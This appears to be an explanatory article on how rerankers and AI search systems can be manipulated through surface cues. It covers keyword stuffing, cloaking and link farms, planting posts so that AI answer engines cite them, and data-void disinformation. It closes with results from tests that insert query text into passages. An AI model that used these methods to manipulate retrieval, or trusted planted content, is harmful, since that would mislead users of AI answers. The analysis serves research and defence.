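# How optimized and machine-written text exploits surface cues in neural rerankers

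## How search systems score a page, and what a surface cue is

A reranker is a model that improves the order of the pages a search system has found for a query. Search engines have long used rerankers to sort results for people. Rerankers now also determine much of what a language model reads before it answers a question, because many AI products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model answers from pages supplied by a search step.

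A high ranking brings readers and customers, so authors have a reason to write for the ranker as well as for the reader. The ranker scores only the text, and some of the properties that raise a page's score, such as repeated query words or smooth prose, are easy to add. Researchers disagree about how strongly neural rerankers reward these properties and how much an author can gain from them, partly because they test different systems and partly because they make claims that sound alike but need different evidence.

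### From query to answer

When someone types "how long does cooked rice keep", the search system may hold millions of passages, too many to score each with a slow, accurate model, so it works in stages. A fast, fairly crude first-stage retriever scores the whole collection and keeps tens or hundreds of candidates. A reranker scores those candidates again with more computation, and a person or a language model then reads the top few.

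The number of candidates kept at each stage varies widely between systems. *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (Nogueira and Cho, 2019) describes a system that retrieves about a thousand candidates, reranks them, and passes the best ten or fifty to a module that produces the answer. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a shopping system in which the reranker receives ten products and the language model receives the top five, then recommends three. A product ranked sixth therefore can't be recommended.

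A reranker can only reorder the pages it receives. If BM25, a word-counting formula, picks the thousand candidates, its recall sets the upper limit on the result, as *Learning-to-Rank with BERT in TF-Ranking* (2020) points out. An author therefore has to write for two rankers that score pages differently, and an edit that raises the reranker's score is wasted if it drops the page from the candidates.

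Rerankers matter more as language models do more of the searching. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) describes search agents, which are language models that call search tools in a loop and reword the query as they go. One search can return more text than the agent can inspect, so the reranker picks what goes into the agent's context. Microsoft, Google Cloud, NVIDIA, Cohere, Voyage AI and Jina AI all sell reranking as a service.

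### BM25 and the price of repetition

BM25 remains both a common first-stage retriever and the baseline for newer rankers. It ignores word order and adds up one contribution for each query word *t* that occurs in passage *d*:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{tf\,(k_1+1)}{tf+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{dl}{avdl}\right)}$$

The term frequency *tf* is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, *dl* is the passage's length in words, and *avdl* is the average length across the collection. An engineer chooses the constants *k*₁ and *b*. When *k*₁ is zero, the score depends only on whether the word is present, and when *k*₁ is very large, the score uses the raw count. Stanford NLP's *Okapi BM25* explains that *b* controls how much length matters, from not at all at zero to fully at one. Typical values are 1.2 to 2 for *k*₁ and about 0.75 for *b*.

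Inverse document frequency (IDF) gives rare words more weight. For a collection of *N* passages, of which *n* contain the word, a standard version is

$$\text{IDF}(t)=\ln\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}$$

In a collection of 8.8 million passages, a word found in a thousand of them has an IDF of about 9.1, and one found in a million has an IDF of about 2.1. A word that appears in more than half of all passages would get a negative weight, so systems usually drop such words or set their weight to zero.

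With *k*₁ = 1.2 and a passage of average length, the fraction becomes 2.2 × *tf* / (*tf* + 1.2). One occurrence of a word scores 1.00 times its IDF, two score 1.38, five score 1.77 and ten score 1.96. The multiplier never reaches 2.2, however often the word is repeated. This ceiling exists because BM25's designers treated the count as evidence for a hidden yes-or-no fact, whether the passage is about the thing the word names, and repetition can only make a "yes" more certain. An older scheme multiplied the raw count by IDF and had no ceiling, so ten occurrences scored ten times as much as one.

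The formula should discount a long passage's term counts if the author is wordy, but not if the passage covers more material. Setting *b* between zero and one in the length term applies a partial discount as a compromise.

Together the two terms reduce, but do not eliminate, the gain from keyword stuffing, the practice of adding query words to a page only to raise its rank. Suppose a 56-word passage of average length contains "cooked" and "rice" once each, both words have the same IDF, and *b* is 0.75. The passage scores 2.00 times that IDF. Adding nine copies of "rice" raises the total to 2.88, although the extra length lowers the contribution of "cooked" to 0.94. Adding 56 copies instead of nine doubles the passage's original length and gives a slightly lower total of 2.83. Moderate repetition of both query words is more effective. With ten occurrences of each, the passage scores 3.83 out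 of a possible 4.40.

### Rankers that learn

BM25 gives a score of zero to a passage about "leftover pilaf" that answers the question but shares no words with it. Neural rankers can score such a passage as relevant. They differ from one another in the stage at which they compare the query with the passage.

A dense retriever uses one model to turn the query and each passage separately into vectors, which are lists of numbers. It then scores each query-passage pair by the similarity of their vectors, often using the dot product, as in the RepLLaMA model that *The Evolution of Reranking Models in Information Retrieval* (2025) describes. The system can compute every passage vector ahead of time and look up the nearest ones when a query arrives, which makes the method fast enough for a whole collection. The drawback is that it has to use the same passage vector for every query.

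A cross-encoder reads the query and passage as a single input, so each word of one can influence how the model represents each word of the other. Its last layer produces a relevance score, and the system ranks passages by that score. Because the model processes each query and passage together, it can't compute anything about the pair in advance, and ranking a hundred candidates takes a hundred scorings. Nogueira and Cho built the first widely known cross-encoder of this kind from BERT, a language model released in 2018. They measured it by mean reciprocal rank, which gives a query 1 if the first relevant passage is in first place, 1/2 if it is in second, and so on, and then averages over queries. Counting only the top ten places, BM25 scored 0.165, the best earlier system 0.281 and the BERT cross-encoder 0.358. Small cross-encoders are still used. For example, *Towards Retrieval Augmented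 Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics* (2026) uses one called MiniLM to rerank physics papers.

An LLM reranker is a large language model with a prompt that asks it to judge candidates. Engineers use three main designs.

- *Scoring one passage (pointwise).* The prompt holds the query and a single passage, and the score is, for instance, the probability that the model's next word would be "relevant". This is cheap, but early versions struggled to keep scores comparable from one passage to another, according to *ResRank* (2026).
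- *Comparing two (pairwise).* The model picks the better of two passages, and the system combines many such verdicts into an order. Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, got results from an open model with 20 billion parameters that held up well against a much larger commercial one. Comparing every pair among a hundred candidates would take 4,950 comparisons.
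- *Sorting a list (listwise).* The model sees a batch of numbered passages and writes out their order, with no scores at all.

*Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) introduced a listwise method that many later systems adopted. ChatGPT could not take a hundred passages at once, so the method sorted twenty at a time, starting at the bottom of the list and moving up ten places after each batch. A passage that starts in last place must finish in the top half of eight batches in a row to reach the final batch, which determines first place. GPT-4, with no training for the task, beat the best supervised reranker in the comparison on average. The order of passages in the prompt can affect a listwise ranker more than a pairwise one, so the first-stage retriever has some influence on the final order even when the reranker reads every passage.

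Rerankers can also use a setwise design, in which the model picks only the best passage from a small set. *Enhancing Transformer-Based Rerankers with Synthetic Data and LLM-Based Supervision* (2025) presents this as a way to make fewer model calls while keeping the benefit of comparing passages.

### What the labels teach

A trained ranker learns to score passages from labeled examples instead of following hand-written rules. *A Deep Look into Neural Ranking Models for Information Retrieval* (Guo, Fan and colleagues, 2019) describes training, in its general form, as a search for the scoring function with the smallest total error over a set of labeled query-passage pairs. Which passages the ranker scores highly depends heavily on who labeled those pairs and how.

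The most influential set is MS MARCO, which Microsoft released in 2016. Its questions come from Bing's query logs, and its 8.8 million passages come from web pages. The survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) reports 532,761 relevant pairs for 502,939 training questions, so a typical question has one passage marked as relevant. The examples of irrelevant passages are less reliable, because the organizers took them from BM25 results that no annotator had marked, and some may be good answers.

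Nogueira and Cho trained their model to give marked passages a probability near one and the others a probability near zero. *Rank-DistiLLM* (2024) describes a more effective recipe, which sets one marked passage *d*⁺ against seven difficult unmarked ones and minimizes

$$L=-\ln\frac{\exp(s_{d^+})}{\sum_{d}\exp(s_d)}$$

where *s* is the model's score and the sum runs over all eight passages. The loss falls whenever the marked passage's score rises relative to the rest, and the reason for the rise plays no part in the formula. If marked passages happen to repeat the question's words more often than unmarked ones, or to read more smoothly, then a model that responds to repetition or smoothness will lower its loss.

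The choice of training examples partly discourages reliance on surface cues and partly encourages it. Passages retrieved by BM25 already share words with the query, so the model has to learn some other difference between relevant and irrelevant passages. But the annotators chose among passages from Bing's top ten, so the labels may reflect whatever features Bing ranked highly at the time. Labels can also come from models. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* had ChatGPT sort twenty candidates for each of 10,000 MS MARCO queries and trained a cross-encoder to reproduce the orders. A cross-encoder trained this way could well learn ChatGPT's biases along with its ranking ability.

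### Surface cues, and three claims about them

A surface cue is a property of a text that correlates with relevance but that an author can change without making the text more useful. Repeated query words are the classic example. They do correlate with relevance, and Guo and colleagues call exact word matching indispensable, especially for rare terms. Whether adding query words helps the reader depends on where they go. Replacing "it" with "cooked rice" may make a sentence clearer, but repeating "cooked rice" in a list at the foot of the page adds no information.

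Fluency is another candidate. Carefully made pages tend to be well written, but a program can polish prose without adding a fact. Researchers often measure fluency by perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text of *n* words is to a given language model:

$$PP=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

If a language model gives each next word in a text a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. In practice, models work with word fragments, but the arithmetic is the same. The value depends on the model used, and a low value doesn't guarantee good writing, since boilerplate is also predictable.

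Discussions of surface cues often run together three claims that need separate evidence.

One claim is that *a model uses a cue*. To show this, an experimenter changes the cue, holds everything else as steady as possible, and measures how the score changes. In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) did this by adding a single stray "Quebec" to a sentence about Quebec, among other edits. They traced the effect through a MiniLM cross-encoder and found that it computes something like BM25. Using a cue is not in itself a fault, since BM25 uses only word counts and length and is a respectable ranker.

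Another claim is that *the cue misleads the model on ordinary text*. For a query about how long rice can be stored, a page on growing rice that mentions rice a dozen times might outrank a page that gives the storage time in one plain sentence. Measuring how often such errors happen requires sound relevance judgments on passages that people wrote for their own purposes, because tests that insert cues artificially cannot measure that rate.

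The strongest claim is that *an author can exploit the cue at will*. To do this, the author has to raise a particular page's ranking for queries that matter, get the page past the first-stage retriever, and stay ahead of rivals who may be making the same edits, without putting off readers or triggering a spam filter.

None of these claims implies the next. A cue can be reliable until authors notice it, as keyword counts were in early web search before people began stuffing pages with keywords. A ranker can also make errors on ordinary text that are too erratic for any author to exploit.

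### What an author can see

How far an author can exploit a ranker depends on what they know about it. An author with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute which change of wording would raise the score most. An author with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. If these include scores, the author can try a hundred small edits and keep each one that helps a little. An author who sees only the order of results can detect an edit's effect only when the page changes position, and so misses many small improvements. A listwise reranker may not produce scores at all.

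Yin and colleagues sort attacks roughly by how much access they need, from fixed text that needs none, through methods that refine a text by watching the system's outputs, to methods that need the weights. They assume that an outsider in realistic settings can observe only the ranked list. Outsiders often see even less, because an AI system shows the public its answer and perhaps its citations, but not the list behind them. An author in this position can still practice on a reranker whose weights are public and hope that the gains carry over to the hidden one. Results from white-box experiments are best taken as evidence of a ranker's vulnerabilities, and are only weak evidence of what a typical website owner could do now.

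### Measures of success

The simplest measures of a page's position are the share of trials in which it ranks first, the share in which it reaches the top five, and its average rank. Yin and colleagues use a different cutoff for each stage of their shopping system, counting the top ten after retrieval, the top five after reranking, and the top three in the final recommendation. Such shares mean little without a baseline, because randomly shuffling ten candidates would put any given page in the top five half the time.

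Other measures follow the quality of the whole list. The most common is normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which uses relevance grades, for example 0 for irrelevant up to 3 for excellent, and gives less credit further down:

$$DCG=\sum_{i}\frac{2^{rel_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad nDCG=\frac{DCG}{DCG\text{ of the best possible order}}$$

Here *rel* is the grade of the passage at rank *i*, and nDCG@5 counts only the top five places. If a query's only relevant passage has grade 1 and ranks first, nDCG is 1. If a manipulated page with no relevant content pushes that passage to second, nDCG drops to 0.63.

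A drop in nDCG therefore measures harm to the searcher, which can differ a lot from gain to the author. If an author lifts a good page above an equally good rival, the author benefits but nDCG does not change. nDCG can also be misleading for rewritten pages, because standard evaluation programs count any passage without a human label as irrelevant. An edited page is a new text, so unless the experimenters obtain a fresh judgment or carry over the old one, a rewrite that improved the page will show up in the results as damage.

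## Spam in working search engines, from repeated keywords to AI answers

Authors have tried to manipulate search rankings for almost as long as the web has had search engines. Their efforts are useful evidence on whether an author can exploit a surface cue at will, because these authors had to beat real engines, rivals and spam filters. The same efforts are much weaker evidence about any single cue, since outsiders can't see how a commercial engine computes its scores.

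*Adversarial Web Search* (Castillo and Davison, 2010) traces how spammers' targets changed. Early spammers filled pages and web addresses with keywords and generated such pages by the million. When search engines began to count links, spammers built networks of pages that linked to one another. Comment forms and wikis later let them put links on other people's sites, and once engines began to learn from clicks, spammers could pose as ordinary users. Spammers did not know exactly which signals an engine used, so their best strategy was to game every signal that might matter.

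### Repeated words and hidden text

In *Web Spam Taxonomy* (2005), Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina classified the spam techniques of the time with help from experts at a major search company. They define web spam as any deliberate action meant to give a page a higher relevance or importance score than its true value justifies. Relevance is how well the page matches the query, and importance is the page's general standing on the web, whatever the query. A stricter test from 2001, cited by Castillo and Davison, exempts only what an author would do if search engines did not exist, or what an engine has permitted in writing. Under that test, an author who replaces "it" with "cooked rice" to attract searches is spamming, even if the sentence becomes clearer.

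Spammers targeted variants of TFIDF, the older relevance formula that multiplies a word's frequency (*TF*) by its *IDF* without any ceiling. *TF* here is the word's share of all the words on the page. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina give the example of a 30-word page that contains "apple" six times, in a collection where four of forty pages contain the word. *TF* is then 0.2, *IDF* in their simplified version is 10, and the page scores 2. Thirty more copies of "apple" would raise *TF* to 36/60 and triple the score to 6. With BM25, if *k*₁ is 1.2, *b* is 0.75 and the average page has 30 words, the same edit would raise the score by only 13%.

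An author can use such a formula to rank highly for a few chosen queries or to appear somewhere in the results for many. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina list four ways to choose the words.

- *Repetition* of a few target words lifts the page for the queries that contain them.
- *Dumping* adds a large number of unrelated words, sometimes a whole dictionary. It works best for queries with rare words, because so few other pages match.
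- *Weaving* inserts spam words at random points in a copied text, such as a news article. The genuine prose around them can hide the repetition from a filter.
- *Phrase stitching* glues together sentences from different sources, which produces a new page quickly and may match queries on any of the original topics.

Engines also gave extra weight to words in a page's title and in anchor text, the clickable words of a link, so spammers put keywords there as well as in the body. They stuffed the keywords meta tag too, a list in the page's code that browsers do not display.

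A page full of repeated words puts off human visitors, so spammers looked for ways to show the search engine one text and the reader another. The simplest was white text on a white background. In cloaking, the web server recognizes a search engine's crawler, the program that collects pages for the index, and sends it a different page from the one people get. In redirection, the crawler indexes a page full of keywords, but that page immediately sends a visitor's browser to another address.

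Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina compare three manual counts from 2002 and 2003, which found spam on 6.9% and 8.1% of sampled pages and on 18% of sampled sites. The crawls differed in date and method, and the people judging the pages may have used different standards for spam. The two researchers estimated that 10 to 15% of the web's content was spam.

### Link farms

Links gave search engines a signal that an author could not simply type into the page. PageRank, the formula that Google made famous, scores a page by the links that point to it:

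$$r(p)=\alpha\sum_{q\to p}\frac{r(q)}{\omega(q)}+\frac{1-\alpha}{N}$$

The sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*, and *ω(q)* is the number of links on *q*, so each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. *N* is the number of pages on the web, and *α* is usually 0.85. The last term gives every page a small fixed amount, even if nobody links to it. According to Castillo and Davison, Google's early publicity presented its rankings as immune to tampering with page content, and spammers turned to links once Google became popular.

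The fixed amount is a weakness, because an author can create thousands of pages, collect it on each of them, and point them all at one target. In the best arrangement that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe, every page of this "spam farm" links to the target, the target links back to every page, and nothing links out. Suppose that the farm has *n* pages besides the target and that no outside page links to it. Solving the formula then gives the target a score of

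$$r(\text{target})=\frac{1+\alpha n}{(1+\alpha)N}$$

With a thousand farm pages, an author who has written nothing anyone wants to read can get a score of 460/*N*, while the average web page scores about 1/*N*.

Links from outside the farm add to this. To get them, spammers posted links in comments on blogs and message boards, and bought expired domain names that other sites still linked to. Some built honey pots, which are sets of useful pages, such as copies of software manuals, with hidden links to the pages the spammer wanted to promote. In one study that Castillo and Davison cite, researchers ranked 100 million pages by PageRank and found that 11 of the top 20 owed their positions to link manipulation.

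Anchor text let groups of people manipulate a ranking without a link farm. In 2004, bloggers around the world linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official home page, and several search engines then returned that page first for the phrase. Google later revised its ranking system to counter these "link bombs".

To make farms more expensive, researchers proposed treating all the pages on a domain as a single unit. A new page costs almost nothing, but a domain name costs a few dollars, and the spammer would need a thousand domains to get the effect that a thousand pages on one domain had before. However, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report that large farms, which had been prohibitively expensive a few years earlier, had become very common as registration and hosting got cheaper.

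### Spreading trust from vetted sites

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, proposed a new way to score sites, starting from a small set of good "seed" sites vetted by human experts. An algorithm follows links outward from the seeds and treats the sites it reaches as probably good. The method relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones, since people who write useful pages have little reason to point readers to spam. Spam pages often link to good ones, so only links from good pages carry information about trust.

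Trust should weaken with each link, because each one is another chance to reach a bad page. TrustRank therefore multiplies the score by *α* at every step. It also splits a site's score among all its links, on the theory that people choose links more carefully when they add only a few. A seed with two links passes half of its trust to each, and one with three links passes a third. In the researchers' illustration, which omits *α*, a page linked from both gets 1/2 + 1/3, or 5/6.

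The full calculation is PageRank with a different last term:

$$t(p)=\alpha\sum_{q\to p}\frac{t(q)}{\omega(q)}+(1-\alpha)\,d(p)$$

With 178 seeds, as in the main experiment, *d(p)* is 1/178 for each seed and zero for every other page. A spam farm therefore starts with no trust, however many pages it has, and can gain trust only through a link from outside. It can then pass that trust back and forth among its pages, which in the arrangement above multiplies the target's share by 1/(1 − *α*²), or about 3.6.

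The team tested the method on all the pages the AltaVista search engine had indexed by August 2003, grouped into 31 million sites. To find useful seeds, they ran PageRank on the web with every link reversed, which favors sites whose links lead to many others. Many of the top candidates were copies of the Open Directory, a large public catalogue of websites, that spammers had made partly to serve as honey pots. The team kept only candidates that appeared in a major web directory, examined 1,250 of them by hand, and accepted 178. Each was run by an identifiable organization, such as a government body, a university or a company, which made the site less likely to deteriorate.

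For the evaluation, they divided the sites into 20 groups by PageRank, with the highest-scoring sites in group 1, and sampled 50 sites from each. Of the 1,000 sites, 748 were usable, and 135 of those were spam. Spam ranked surprisingly high under PageRank, making up almost 20% of the sampled sites in group 2 and about half of those in groups 9 and 10. When the team regrouped the sites by TrustRank, the top five groups contained almost no spam. Spam sites from PageRank's group 2 fell by seven groups on average, while good sites mostly stayed in place.

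TrustRank did less for obscure sites. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so they all received zero trust, good and bad alike. A new, honest site would also receive none until a trusted site linked to it. The evaluation also depended on one person's judgment, because Gyöngyi classified the sites himself after watching professional spam hunters at work. Gyöngyi and colleagues explain that they could not find an industry expert who could spare several weeks for the task.

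To get a good TrustRank score, a spammer needs a link from a good site, which they can get by posting on message boards or setting up honey pots. The TrustRank team could not decide whether 22 of the sites they sampled were good, because those sites hosted personal pages by a large and uncontrolled group of authors. Social media later created the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

Search companies and blog software makers responded to spam links in comments by adopting *nofollow*, a label that tells a search engine not to treat a link as an endorsement. A spam link with this label does not improve its target's ranking in engines that respect the label. Castillo and Davison note that spammers kept posting such comments because they stop using a technique only when they realize it no longer works.

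### Detecting spam from the text

Link analysis requires a map of the web and can't judge a page that has no links. Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, asked how much a search engine could learn from the page alone. They drew a random sample of 17,168 English pages from 105 million that Microsoft's MSN Search had crawled in August 2004, inspected each by hand, and judged 2,364 (13.8%) to be spam. MSN Search already filtered out some spam, so the share on the web as a whole was probably higher.

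The researchers then looked for measurable properties that separated the two groups, including direct signs of keyword stuffing. Pages with 24 or more words in the title were more likely than not to be spam, although only 1.2% of pages had such long titles. Unusually long words were another sign, because spammers ran words together, as in "freemp3", to catch people who forgot the space. Half of the pages averaging eight letters per word were spam, as was every sampled page averaging ten.

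Repetitive pages shrink more under file compression because a program such as GZIP stores a repeated passage as a short reference to its first occurrence. Of the sampled pages that shrank to a quarter of their size or less, 70% were spam. But compression was a poor detector by itself, finding 27.9% of the spam and misclassifying 12.0% of all sampled pages.

Other features measured how natural the wording was. Text made of random dictionary words contains too few common words such as "the" and "of", so the team counted those. They also computed how probable the third word in each three-word sequence was after the first two, using frequencies from their own crawl. This is a form of perplexity based on word counts instead of a neural language model. Spam was more common among very predictable pages, probably because they repeated themselves, and among very unpredictable ones, probably because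 they contained random words. Prose from a modern language model would likely fall between these extremes, where this feature does not indicate spam.

No single feature worked well enough, so Ntoulas and colleagues combined them with about thirty others in a decision tree, a program that sorts pages through a series of yes-or-no tests. They trained it on nine tenths of the sample and tested it on the remaining tenth, then repeated this with a different tenth each time until they had tested every page. A single tree found 82.1% of the spam. A weighted vote among ten trees, each trained with more emphasis on the pages earlier trees got wrong, raised this to 86.2%.

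| | Spam pages | Legitimate pages |
|---|---:|---:|
| In the sample | 2,364 | 14,804 |
| Classified correctly | 2,037 | 14,605 |
| Classified wrongly | 327 | 199 |

An error rate of 1.3% on legitimate pages would mean wrongly flagging about 660,000 English pages in the full crawl. An operator might therefore prefer to lower a suspected page's rank slightly instead of deleting it.

The test also used spam written before the detector existed. Spam is harder to catch when its author knows about the filter and rewrites the page to pass it. Ntoulas and colleagues point out that adding common words to meaningless text would defeat their common-word test, and they expected accuracy to decline as spammers adjusted. They thought fooling every feature at once would be relatively hard, which was reasonable when spam programs mostly copied, repeated or shuffled words.

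### Product reviews, 2022 to 2023

By the 2020s, commercial search engines had been using spam defenses for two decades. *A Longitudinal Investigation of SEO Spam in Search Engines* (Bevendorff and Wiegmann, 2024) measured the spam that still got through. Search engine optimization (SEO) is the practice of raising a site's rank, by legitimate or deceptive means. The researchers chose product reviews, where a high rank is worth money because many sites use affiliate marketing, earning a commission when a reader follows a link and buys something.

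They collected results from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo every two weeks for 7,392 queries like "best headphones". Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse* gives the period as 26 October 2022 to 19 September 2023, enough for roughly two dozen snapshots.

Higher-ranked pages were, on average, more heavily optimized and carried more affiliate marketing, and they showed signs of lower text quality. In a passage reproduced by the research blog beSpacific, the team adds that only a small portion of product reviews on the web use affiliate marketing, but most of the search results do. 404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find* quotes their conclusion that a significant number of the high-ranking reviews were outright spam.

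*Google search result quality getting worse due to 'SEO spam'* (2024) quotes the researchers as finding that updates to the engines' ranking systems, especially Google's, had "a temporary positive effect", but that the engines seemed to be losing to spam overall. Results improved after an update and then got worse again, a pattern Search Engine Land compares to Whac-A-Mole. Snapshots taken two weeks apart can show that a gain faded, but not the day it reversed or any change that came and went in between.

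These measurements are good evidence that optimization is profitable, since the optimized pages held the top positions and sites would be unlikely to keep spending on it otherwise. They don't establish that optimized wording caused the high ranks. A company that earns commissions can afford to optimize its text, but also to build links, publish often and cover more products, so an engine that ignored wording altogether might still rank it first. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to change a page's text without changing its links, site or history, which nobody can do just by observing search results.

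The choice of queries also limits the finding. Commissions give authors an unusually strong motive to manipulate product searches, so the share of spam in results for "best headphones" is a poor guide to the share for a question about cooked rice.

### AI answers in 2026

Authors now also practice generative engine optimization (GEO), changing web content so that AI answer systems show, cite or recommend it. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) summarizes earlier work by Aggarwal and colleagues, which found that authoritative language, citations, quotations and statistics can affect whether a source appears in a generated answer. Whether using them is spam depends on the edit, since a correct statistic may help the reader but a more confident tone adds no information.

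Google responded by extending its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine, Southern (2026) reported in June in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*. Southern cites a Cornell Tech paper as evidence that enforcing the extended policies at the source is difficult.

Spam will probably be hard to keep out of AI answers, partly because those answers draw on posts by ordinary users. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* examines which sources AI systems use when they search repeatedly and write up what they find, and whether an attacker can plant material in those sources. It cites a study by Mochizuki and colleagues in which about 30% of the citations in AI answers to political questions were to user-generated content. A search company can remove a spammer's own website from its index, but removing a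 large forum over a few planted comments would also remove everything else on it, and a planted comment may look like any other. Forum operators have the most direct controls, such as limiting how often people can post and banning abusers.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports a field test of how easily planted posts reach AI answers. The researchers invented ten harmless topics, including products, places, foods and an abstract concept, each with a fictitious name and distinctive details they could recognize later. They published one post about each topic on YouTube and on two Chinese sites, the portal Sohu and the programmers' community CSDN, which had worked best in an earlier trial. They then asked ten AI search platforms three questions about each topic every day for a week, which produced 2,100 answers.

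Nine of the ten topics succeeded, all with a first citation within two days, but the bar was low: one citation or repeated detail in 210 answers was enough. Overall, 32.4% of the answers cited a planted post and 28.8% repeated one of the distinctive details. For the invented concept, 76 of 210 answers cited a planted post, slightly more than average. The tenth topic apparently failed because the platforms misread its name or rewrote it into something else, so they never selected the planted pages.

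Doubao, Perplexity and Yuanbao cited the posts for the most topics, while DeepSeek cited none of them. DeepSeek may have a better filter, but its index may also have missed the posts, its retriever may have ranked them too low, or its language model may have received them and cited other sources. The answers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The successes are hard to interpret for a related reason. If a word is new, only the experimenter's planted pages contain it, and a search system that returns them is matching the query correctly. In a collection of 8.8 million passages, a word that occurs in three has an IDF of about 14.7, so even plain BM25 would rank those three first without keyword stuffing or polished prose. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina had already written in 2005 that dumping works best for obscure queries. The test therefore shows that AI search systems will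 repeat an unsupported claim when nothing contradicts it, but it gives little information about whether a planted page could displace good ones.

Attackers can create such gaps on purpose. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) considers a disinformer who spreads an invented term, such as "Algorithmic Sanctuary Zones", and waits for people to ask an AI system about it. The disinformer can also attach an invented detail to a real event. For example, people might hear that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red and then ask a question that mentions both the airshow and the color. The researchers discarded terms with established meanings, so these attacks also avoid competition from genuine pages.

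Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a case in which ChatGPT recommended a deodorant brand that a researcher had made up, ahead of genuine ones. Beating real competitors is closer to what a commercial spammer wants than success without competition, but this is an anecdote about one brand on one system and gives no success rate.

*Content farms.* AI has also made it cheaper to fill whole websites. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*, report figures from DoubleVerify, a company that measures online advertising. Monthly ad requests to pages of low-quality AI-generated content rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. In the second quarter, there were more than five times as many such sites as a year earlier, but their total traffic was only four times as high, so the average site drew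 less traffic than before.

A page sends an ad request when it has an ad space to fill, so these figures track income more closely than a count of websites would. Growth in the number of sites is weak evidence of success, since comment spammers also kept posting after their links had stopped working. Growth in traffic is stronger evidence, because it suggests that people or programs are loading the pages. But the totals combine visitors from search engines and AI answers with those from social media and advertising, and they can't show that any ranker preferred the machine-written text.

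### Which countermeasures lasted

Ntoulas and colleagues call the contest between spammers and search engines an arms race, which, taken literally, implies that every defense eventually fails and must be replaced. Product search in 2022 and 2023 fits that description well, but some older cases do not, because the defense ended the spam technique.

After heavy spamming, for example, search engines gave keywords in meta tags low priority or ignored them. Authors gain nothing by stuffing tags that an engine ignores, but the engine also loses what honest authors wrote there, so ignoring the text is a poor option for the body of the page. White text on a white background had also lost its value by 2010, when Castillo and Davison described it as generally useless. A program can detect this trick without judging the writing, because the text that the engine indexes differs from the text that the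 reader sees.

Cloaking has the same weakness in principle but takes more work to detect. A checker has to fetch the page both as a crawler and as an ordinary browser, sometimes twice each way to rule out normal changes. Engines don't have the resources to do this for every page, and spammers reportedly share lists of crawlers' IP addresses.

Filters that judge the wording itself are easier to evade, because an author controls every word and can keep revising until the text passes. The features used to detect spam in 2006 worked because spam programs produced badly written text. A spammer could have evaded many of them by paying people to write fluent copy, and that expense protected the search engine more than the features did. Language models have removed most of the expense, though detectors have also changed since 2006.

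Signals from outside the page have held up better, despite link farms. Castillo and Davison report that later studies confirmed that TrustRank can demote spam. They also believed that most engines still used some form of PageRank, although it probably contributed little to the final order compared with other signals. Engines by then combined hundreds of signals or more, so a spammer gained less by faking one.

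Whether spam is worthwhile seems to depend on how much it costs compared with what it earns. Castillo and Davison cite estimates from 2005 that a spammer made about six dollars on each sale of Viagra and a few dollars on a sale through Amazon or eBay. If a spam farm needs a thousand domains at five dollars each, its owner must sell Viagra to more than 800 people before making a profit, and has to start again if the search engine bans the domains. Penalties make spam riskier for respectable companies too. In 2006 Google temporarily removed BMW's German website from its index, a loss that few businesses would risk for a slightly better rank. Ntoulas and colleagues write that "victory does not require perfection", because a filter only has to catch enough spam to make it unprofitable.

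External signals help against spam only while they are hard to obtain, and that can change. Domain names got cheaper and link farms multiplied. Posting on a well-known platform is free, and the planted posts in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* may have benefited from the standing of the sites that hosted them. Links from universities and government offices are still hard to get, but a reranker that reads only the query and the passage cannot use them, so any protection they offer has to come from another part of the search system.

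## Tests that insert query words and stray sentences into passages

In an insertion test, an experimenter adds text to a passage and has a reranker score it again for the same query against the same competing passages. This separates the effect of the wording from the effects of links, site history and rival pages, which also influence rank on a working search engine. The addition can still affect the score in more than one way, because an inserted query also lengthens the passage and pushes its original opening further down. Varying the kind of text, the number of copies and the position helps to distinguish these effects.

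*Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025) ran such tests on five dense retrievers, four rerankers and two large language models that grade passages for relevance. Its main queries came from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Human assessors for those tracks graded MS MARCO passages from 0 to 3.

### Adding the query to an unrelated passage

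For each query, Tamber and Lin drew five random passages from MS MARCO, put the query at the start of each, and ranked these modified passages against the top 100 passages from BM25. A passage about plumbing that opens with "how long does cooked rice keep" doesn't answer the question, so a good reranker should put it at or near the bottom.

They also built scrambled passages from words drawn at random from the collection, and ran a version of the test with keywords only, leaving out common words such as "how" and "does". The table gives the percentage of altered passages that ranked first.

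| Reranker | Query in random passage, once | Three times | Query in scrambled words, once | Three times | Keywords in random passage, once | Three times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MiniLM | 13.0 | 24.7 | 8.9 | 20.2 | 6.0 | 13.4 |
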